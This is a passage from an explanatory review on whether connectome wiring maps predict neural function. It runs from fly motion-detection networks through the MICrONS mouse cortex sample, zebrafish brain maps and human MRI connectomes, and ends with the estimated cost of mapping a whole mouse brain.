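Trained networks have a related problem, because their parameters have already adapted to one wiring. Liu demonstrated this with a mirrored version of flyvis, the set of 50 networks that Lappalainen's team trained to detect motion. Mirroring reverses the direction each connection comes from, so an input from the column above a cell now comes from the column below it. With unchanged parameters, the mirrored network responds to a scene exactly as the original responds to the same scene rotated by 180 degrees. It loses no information about motion, and needs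 only a decoder that rotates its answers back.

That makes it a useful control, because a fair test should find the mirrored wiring about as good as the original. With a suitably rotated decoder, its error is typically within 0.07 of the original's. Liu compared it with a network in which the synapse counts had been shuffled among positions, which destroys the spatial pattern of each cell's inputs. These are typical errors for five of the models:

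| Wiring | Original parameters and decoder | After 2,000 more training steps | After 20,000 more steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 5.25 | 5.26 | 5.33 |
| Shuffled positions | 5.74 | 5.50 | 5.47 |
| Mirrored | 7.01 | 5.71 | 5.60 |

With the original decoder, the mirrored network did worse than a network that ignored the film and always answered "no motion", which would have an error of 5.77. Its error was higher than the shuffled version's in all 50 models. More training narrowed the gap but left the order unchanged. But when Liu continued training one model to 100,000 steps, the order depended on when during training the networks were compared.

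A modeller who relied on this test would conclude that the mirrored wiring is worse than the shuffled wiring, although a nearly perfect solution for the mirrored wiring is known. Training started from parameters and a decoder suited to the real wiring, and these are far from the mirrored network's solution.

Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, had already found that starting values could make the real wiring appear better in flyvis. When training began with parameters taken from the real network, the real wiring had an error of 0.51 after five steps, compared with 0.70 for a randomly connected network. When both began with the same untrained values, their errors were almost identical. The real wiring also seemed to need less activity, but this difference disappeared when Dhiman scrambled the wiring by swapping the targets of connections instead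 of placing connections at random.

The experiment is good evidence about starting values but much weaker evidence that the wiring makes no difference. Dhiman stopped after ten training steps, while the original networks were trained for about 250,000. The scrambling was also mild, with 250,000 swaps in a network of 1.5 million connections. Each swap moves two connections, so at least two-thirds stayed where they were.

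The obvious next step is to fully train real and scrambled versions of flyvis from the same untrained values. Liu first trained the version with the real wiring, but after 250,000 steps its error was 5.59, higher than that of most of the published models, so Liu left the comparison for later work.

### Training every wiring from the start

Cho, Kang and Kim (2026), in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, did train each wiring separately, using a different network with all the connections in the male fly's map. They ignored the measured synapse counts and signs and let training set the strength of every connection. Networks with the real wiring correctly answered 92.8 per cent of new sums with answers up to 100, compared with 67.9 per cent for the target-swapped networks. On a task that required matching sentences to the order of two touches on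 a fly's legs, the real wiring scored 61.6 per cent and the target-swapped wiring 44.2 per cent.

The advantage on the language task appeared with four different placements of the network's inputs and outputs. Cho and colleagues chose some of their settings using one of these placements, but the advantage in the other three makes it less likely that a lucky choice explains the result. These results are better evidence than shared tuning that the arrangement of a fly's connections helps a network learn.

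The advantage may have nothing to do with the wiring being a fly's. Flies do not add numbers, so the wiring cannot have evolved for that. The advantage may arise because about 30 per cent of the real connections have a partner running in the opposite direction, compared with 0.5 per cent after the swaps. Any network with as many two-way connections might do equally well, and Cho and colleagues suggest testing scrambles that preserve them. Bertamini and colleagues made a comparison of this kind with their human networks and found that an artificial network with mostly local connections and a few long ones performed as well as the human wiring or better.

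### When the map itself is uncertain

All these comparisons treat the measured wiring as correct. Yad and Nabila tested how much the choice of map matters, using nine maps of the compass circuit from four flies. Some maps came from the same fly and differed only in one step, such as how software detected the synapses. On their main measure, two maps of one fly made with different synapse detectors differed about 80 per cent as much as the maps of the two most similar flies.

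The researchers trained networks on each fly's wiring to hold a heading. Most had an error of about 1 degree or less. When the researchers strengthened or weakened every connection by 1 per cent, the error rose to between 10 and 28 degrees. This happened because the networks, like the two-neuron memory described earlier, had learned to keep their feedback almost exactly at the value that sustains activity.

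The trained parameters did not work on any other fly's wiring either. The typical error was between 82 and 92 degrees, close to the 90 degrees that guessing gives. Some networks even failed on a second version of the map they had trained on. The main difference was that the second version included some weak connections.

This weakens many comparisons that use shared tuning. If a model fails with another accurate map of the same circuit, its failure with a scrambled map is weak evidence that the real wiring is special. Yad and Nabila recommend first checking whether the model still works after a 1 per cent change in its connections, and with a second reconstruction of the circuit, preferably from the same animal.

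Adjusting about 30 values, one for each cell type, removed most of the error when the maps differed only in which weak connections they included. In networks trained with random noise to make them more robust, the adjustment reduced the typical error from 45 to 8 degrees. When the maps came from different flies, it reduced the error only from 88 to 57 degrees. Networks trained with more noise tolerated changes to their wiring better but held a heading less accurately. At the highest level of noise, the typical error was 21 degrees even on a network's own wiring.

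## Mouse and human brains: what larger maps add

Most of the successes in flies depend on biologists being able to find the same neuron, or the same small group of neurons, in different flies. This allowed Shiu's team to simulate one fly's wiring and test the predictions on other flies, and Lappalainen's team to give every neuron of a type the same properties. Biologists can sort the neurons of a mouse's cortex into types, but they can rarely find one mouse's neuron in another mouse. Two neighbouring cells of the same type may respond most strongly to edges of different orientations, so biologists can infer less about what a cell does from its type than they can in flies.

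Experience also shapes much of the wiring in a mammal's cortex, so some details of any map are unique to the animal it came from. Mammals have far more neurons than flies, too. A mouse brain has roughly 70 million, more than 400 times as many as the male fly's nervous system, and a human brain has over a thousand times as many as a mouse's.

### A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex

The best evidence about wiring and function in a mammal comes from the sample that Bae and colleagues mapped for the MICrONS project (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks). IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, funded the work. The sample measured 1.3 by 0.87 by 0.82 millimetres in the living brain. It included part of the primary visual cortex, where visual signals first reach the cortex, and parts of three higher visual areas.

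The researchers recorded from the mouse in 14 sessions while it stood or walked on a treadmill with its head held still. In each session it watched about 84 minutes of video, mostly ten-second clips from films, sports footage and computer-generated scenes. Only excitatory neurons carried the fluorescent indicator, so the recordings exclude inhibitory neurons.

The team then cut the tissue into 27,972 slices. People watched the cutting machine in shifts for 12 days, ready to stop it if it began to lose slices. Five electron microscopes took about six months to image the slices and produced two petabytes of data. Software reported half a billion synapses in the images. About 96 per cent of those were real, and the software found 89 per cent of all the real synapses, which is better than in the male fly.

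Tracing the axons was much harder. The software attached 99 per cent of incoming synapses to the correct receiving cell, but it often broke up the thin axons that make those synapses. By September 2024, proofreaders had corrected the axons of 1,433 neurons, some much more completely than others. One of these neurons makes 1,412 synapses within the sample. Of these, 1,053 lead to an identifiable cell, including 365 that lead to a cell the researchers had also recorded from.

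### Similar neurons connect more often

*Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (Ding, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) used this sample to test whether neurons that respond to similar things tend to connect. The study started with 148 recorded neurons whose axons people had proofread and 4,811 recorded neurons that receive synapses from them.

To measure how similarly neurons respond, they built a "digital twin", an artificial neural network trained to predict each recorded neuron's response to a video. They ran 250 new clips through the twin and calculated how strongly the predicted responses of each pair of neurons correlated. In experiments on other mice, the twin's correlations closely matched measured ones and were more accurate than correlations measured directly with only six clips, the number the MICrONS mouse saw repeatedly.

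Similar neurons might connect more often simply because they are close together. To test this, Ding and colleagues compared each neuron's partners with two other groups: near misses, whose dendrites come within 5 micrometres of the axon but receive no synapse from it, and cells in the same region that the axon never approaches so closely. The partners were the most similar to the sending neuron, followed by the near misses. This held within the primary visual cortex, within the higher areas, and for connections in either direction between them. Proximity therefore explains only part of the preference.

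The twin also separates what a neuron responds to from where in the visual field it responds. Axons tended to run alongside the dendrites of cells similar in either respect. But once an axon and a dendrite were close, only similarity in what the cells responded to made a synapse more likely.

The preference for connecting to similar cells is an average over many pairs and reveals little about any one of them. Across 6,608 connected pairs, the correlation between similarity and synapse size was 0.032, so similarity accounts for about 0.1 per cent of the variation in size. With thousands of pairs, an effect this small is easy to distinguish from chance, but it is useless for predicting the size of a particular synapse. The preference for similar cells may be stronger than it appears, because incomplete axons make some connected cells look as if they only come close to each other.

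Ding and colleagues also found that cells that receive input from the same neuron resemble one another more than a preference for similar partners alone would produce. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* reports that, in the same map, connections in the upper layers reflect differences in how much cells tolerate changes in an image. Rules like these may eventually explain more of the wiring than similarity between pairs of cells does.

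The preference for similar partners may also be useful. When Ding and colleagues trained an artificial network of 1,000 units to classify images, it developed a similar preference. Removing connections between similar units harmed its performance more than removing random connections of equal strength.

### From similar pairs to one neuron's responses

Ding and colleagues studied how the chance that two neurons connect depends on their responses. Inferring function from a connectome requires the reverse, predicting what a neuron responds to from its inputs. This could still work even if responses and connections are only weakly related in pairs of neurons, because each neuron adds up many inputs.

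Suppose that a neuron has N inputs of equal strength. Each has a correlation of c with the neuron's own responses, and the inputs have an average correlation of ρ with one another. The correlation between their sum and the neuron's responses is

c√N / √(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If c is 0.05 and ρ is 0.005, two inputs give a correlation of only 0.07, but a thousand give 0.65. Someone who knows all thousand inputs can therefore predict a neuron's responses fairly well, even though each input is only weakly informative.

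Most inputs to the neurons in Ding and colleagues' study are unknown. The 6,608 pairs average fewer than two known inputs per receiving neuron, while a cortical neuron can have thousands. The analysis also includes no inhibitory inputs. MICrONS has therefore established a general rule about cortical wiring but has not yet shown how well wiring predicts an individual neuron's responses.

Any such prediction will have to compete with models that use no wiring data, such as the digital twin. Lässig (2026), in *Reading a neuron's tuning from its correlations with other neurons*, built another from the MICrONS recordings. Its only input was a table of the correlations between 512 neurons' responses, with no information about what the mouse saw. After training on other neurons from the same mouse, it correctly predicted whether a neuron prefers horizontal or vertical edges 79 per cent of the time,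 compared with 56 per cent for always choosing the more common answer. This shows that recordings can reveal some of a neuron's tuning without a wiring map, although the model could not identify diagonal preferences.

### Simulating the visual cortex from averages

The map is already useful for building simulations. In *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit*, Ito, Haufler and colleagues (2026) simulated about 67,000 neurons of the mouse's primary visual cortex, with 24 million connections. They used MICrONS and a second mouse map to calculate how often cells of each type connect at each distance and how many inputs they receive. They then drew connections at random to match these statistics, rather than copying the connections of particular neurons. They took the properties of the cells and the range of synapse strengths from laboratory measurements.

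Lappalainen's team trained their fly network on a task. Ito and colleagues doubted that a single task captures everything the mouse's visual cortex does, so they adjusted their model's synapse strengths to match recordings of responses to a blank screen and moving stripes. The model's median score for similarity to real firing rates rose from 0.21 to 0.70 for stripes, and from 0.24 to 0.65 for photographs, which it had not trained on. The wiring statistics and cell properties alone had not produced realistic activity levels.

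The model also correctly predicted that near-projecting cells, a class of excitatory cells in layer 5 of the cortex, respond less reliably to photographs than the layer's other excitatory cells, even though its training targets were the same for all of them. The MICrONS recordings showed the same difference. One possible reason is that near-projecting cells receive fewer synapses. In the map, they typically receive about 680, compared with about 2,550 and 7,400 for the other two classes.

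Other results show that activity can reveal little about synapses. Ito and colleagues trained a second set of models without requiring realistic synapse strengths, and these matched the recorded activity about as well as the first set. In the original models, connections between upper-layer excitatory cells were stronger when the cells preferred the same direction of motion, but in the new ones they were weaker when the cells preferred similar orientations. Firing rates and selectivity alone gave no reason to prefer the models with more realistic synapses.

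*Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases for recurrent neural networks* (2026) uses the MICrONS data differently, taking the neurons' positions, connections and responses as constraints on artificial networks. Success would show that these constraints help a machine learn, but it would not show what the mouse's neurons compute.

### A whole fish brain with recordings

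The main problem with the mouse sample is that many axons come from or lead to places outside it. Larval zebrafish avoid this problem. They are also small and nearly transparent, so a microscope can record activity throughout the brain before researchers map its wiring.

Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire* describes a project that recorded the brain activity of one six-day-old fish during several behaviours, then mapped the wiring of about 140,000 of its neurons. Google Research (2025) puts the number of recorded neurons at roughly 70,000. Proofreading will take about 35 person-years and is not finished. Outside laboratories can request the current version if they agree not to submit papers based on it before December 2027.

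So far, researchers have used the fish data to test ideas about particular circuits, but they have not published scores for predicting activity from the whole map. *Connectivity and dynamics across an entire vertebrate brain* (Chen, 2026) describes using the data to support or reject such ideas, including ones about the circuits behind the reflex that keeps the eyes steady.

*A connectomic resource for neural cataloguing and circuit dissection* (2025) presents a map of another larva, with genetic labels that mark more than 40,000 neurons as excitatory or inhibitory. The paper uses the map to examine and validate three circuits. In one, which adds up visual motion over time, cells excite others on their own side of the brain and inhibit cells on the opposite side. As in the fly, researchers already knew what this circuit does.

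In *Structural and genetic determinants of zebrafish functional brain networks*, Legare (2025) recorded more broadly, from about 50,000 neurons. According to a commentary by He, Morra and Naumann (2025), features of the wiring and genetic markers predicted which parts of the brain were active together. As in the worm, correlated activity is an imperfect measure of signalling, so this is a weaker test than predicting the activity of individual neurons.

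The most informative test would be to use a fish's own wiring to predict recordings withheld from the model, then do the same without the wiring and with scrambled wiring. Lueckmann's team found a large benefit from the wiring in a simulated fish. The new data should show whether this also holds in a real fish, where recordings are noisy and synapse strengths are unknown.

### Human "connectomes" from MRI

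Many studies of people use "connectome" for a much coarser map made with diffusion MRI, which measures how water moves through the living brain. Water spreads more easily along bundles of axons than across them, so software can estimate where the large bundles run. Researchers usually divide the brain into between 100 and 400 regions and estimate how strongly each pair is linked. Constable (2026) notes in *Structure–function relationships across scales* that one region can contain tens of millions of neurons with different functions. The scan does not show synapses, whether a connection excites or inhibits, or which way signals travel along a bundle. The 200 human maps that Bertamini's team tested were of this kind.

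Functional MRI tracks changes in blood oxygen, which indirectly reflect the activity of neurons. If the signals from two regions rise and fall together, researchers say the regions have strong functional connectivity. This correlation is quite different from the functional connections that Randi's team found in the worm by activating neurons.

Researchers compare the two kinds of map by checking, across all pairs of regions, whether those with more fibres between them also have more similar activity. These pairs usually do, to a moderate degree. But many pairs with no direct bundle are also active together, because signals can reach both through other regions.

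The match is generally closer in areas that handle the senses and movement than in association areas, which combine many kinds of information and contribute to abilities such as planning. This is probably because activity in sensory areas follows incoming signals along a few strong and fairly direct routes. Association areas receive signals by many indirect routes, and which routes matter most can change with the task. Constable argues that patterns of activity change flexibly while the anatomy stays fixed, and describes studies in which changes within regions were consistent enough to identify what a person was doing.

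Part of the difference may come from the method. Constable points out that the anatomical borders between regions are unclear outside the main sensory and motor areas. A region drawn in an association area is therefore more likely to combine groups of neurons that do different things, and averaging over them would weaken any match with the wiring.

Even a perfect match would not show how the regions interact. Suppose a bundle joins regions B and C, and the correlation between their activity is 0.71. That correlation would arise if C copied B and added an equal amount of random variation of its own, or if B copied C in the same way. The two scans would be the same in both cases, but silencing B would remove half of the variation in C in the first case and have no effect on C in the second.

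Researchers have also used electron microscopes to image samples of human cortex of about a cubic millimetre. They found axons tied in knots and some pairs of neurons with much stronger connections than expected. Jain and Lichtman point out that each sample is about a millionth of a human brain. Researchers cannot do to a person what they did to the MICrONS mouse, so evidence linking wiring to activity at this scale will have to come mostly from other animals.

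### Whether to map a whole mouse brain

The best scientific argument for a whole mouse connectome is that it would show both ends of every axon, including those that cross the edge of the MICrONS sample. Supporters expect much more. Jain and Lichtman write that many laboratories are working on ways to map a whole mouse brain, and they hope machine-learning models will use connectomes to simulate circuits and identify "fingerprints" of neurological and psychiatric diseases. In Neuroscience News' *World's Most Detailed Brain Map Built From a Grain of Brain Tissue*, David Markowitz, who coordinated MICrONS at IARPA, compares its potential to that of the Human Genome Project and says it prepares the way for mapping a whole brain. The comparison is too generous in one respect, because one genome sequence could serve as a reference for everyone only because any two people's genomes are nearly identical,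 and nobody can match up the cortical neurons of two mice in that way.

The costs depend mainly on proofreading. In MICrONS, correcting an axon took between 100 and 1,000 edits, and a full-time proofreader could make 400 to 600 a week. The table applies these rates and the zebrafish project's rate to 70 million neurons, assuming that a year of one person's work costs $50,000.

| Rate of proofreading | Time per neuron | Person-years for a mouse brain | Cost |
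|---|---|---|---|
| Zebrafish project | Half an hour | 17,500 | $0.9 billion |
| MICrONS, 100 edits at 600 a week | Most of a day | 230,000 | $12 billion |
| MICrONS, 1,000 edits at 400 a week | Two and a half weeks | 3.5 million | $175 billion |

These calculations are rough. More than half of a mouse's neurons are in the cerebellum, mostly small cells with fairly simple axons, so the last row is almost certainly too high. But an axon that crosses the whole brain needs more work than one that leaves the sample after a millimetre. Either way, the project is realistic only if software does nearly all the proofreading. In MICrONS, software had made more than 164,000 corrections, and the released map contained about a million corrections in total.

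Imaging would be a smaller but still large obstacle. A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres, so the five MICrONS microscopes would need about 250 years to image one. Finishing sooner would require hundreds of microscopes or a faster method. The images would take up about an exabyte of storage, 500 times as much as MICrONS produced.

The case for spending the money on experiments instead is that researchers now lack more than wiring data. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* says that researchers rarely have wiring and activity from the same animal, and that it is hard to determine a model's parameters from recordings alone. It calls for more data from experiments that change neurons' activity and measure the effects. Such experiments can show the sign and strength of a connection directly, and researchers can repeat them when the animal is hungry, asleep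 or learning.

A whole mouse connectome would do little to fix this shortage. The MICrONS recordings covered a layer half a millimetre thick, and nobody can record from every neuron in a mouse brain. Most of the map would therefore have no matching recordings of activity. Ito's models suggest that many sets of synapse strengths could then produce the recorded activity.

If the goal is to predict what neurons do, it makes sense to finish the cheaper projects first. Ding and colleagues expect further proofreading of the MICrONS sample to be very valuable, and its recordings already exist. If proofreading identified hundreds of inputs to each of a few neurons, researchers could test whether those inputs predict the neurons' responses better than inputs chosen at random from the same cell types and distances. If the real inputs did no better, a map 500 times larger would be a poor investment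 for this purpose.

A map of the whole mouse brain would be valuable as anatomy whatever the outcome of that test. Finding the signs of a disease requires mapping many brains with the disease and many without it, so the cost of the first mouse connectome matters less than the cost of later ones.
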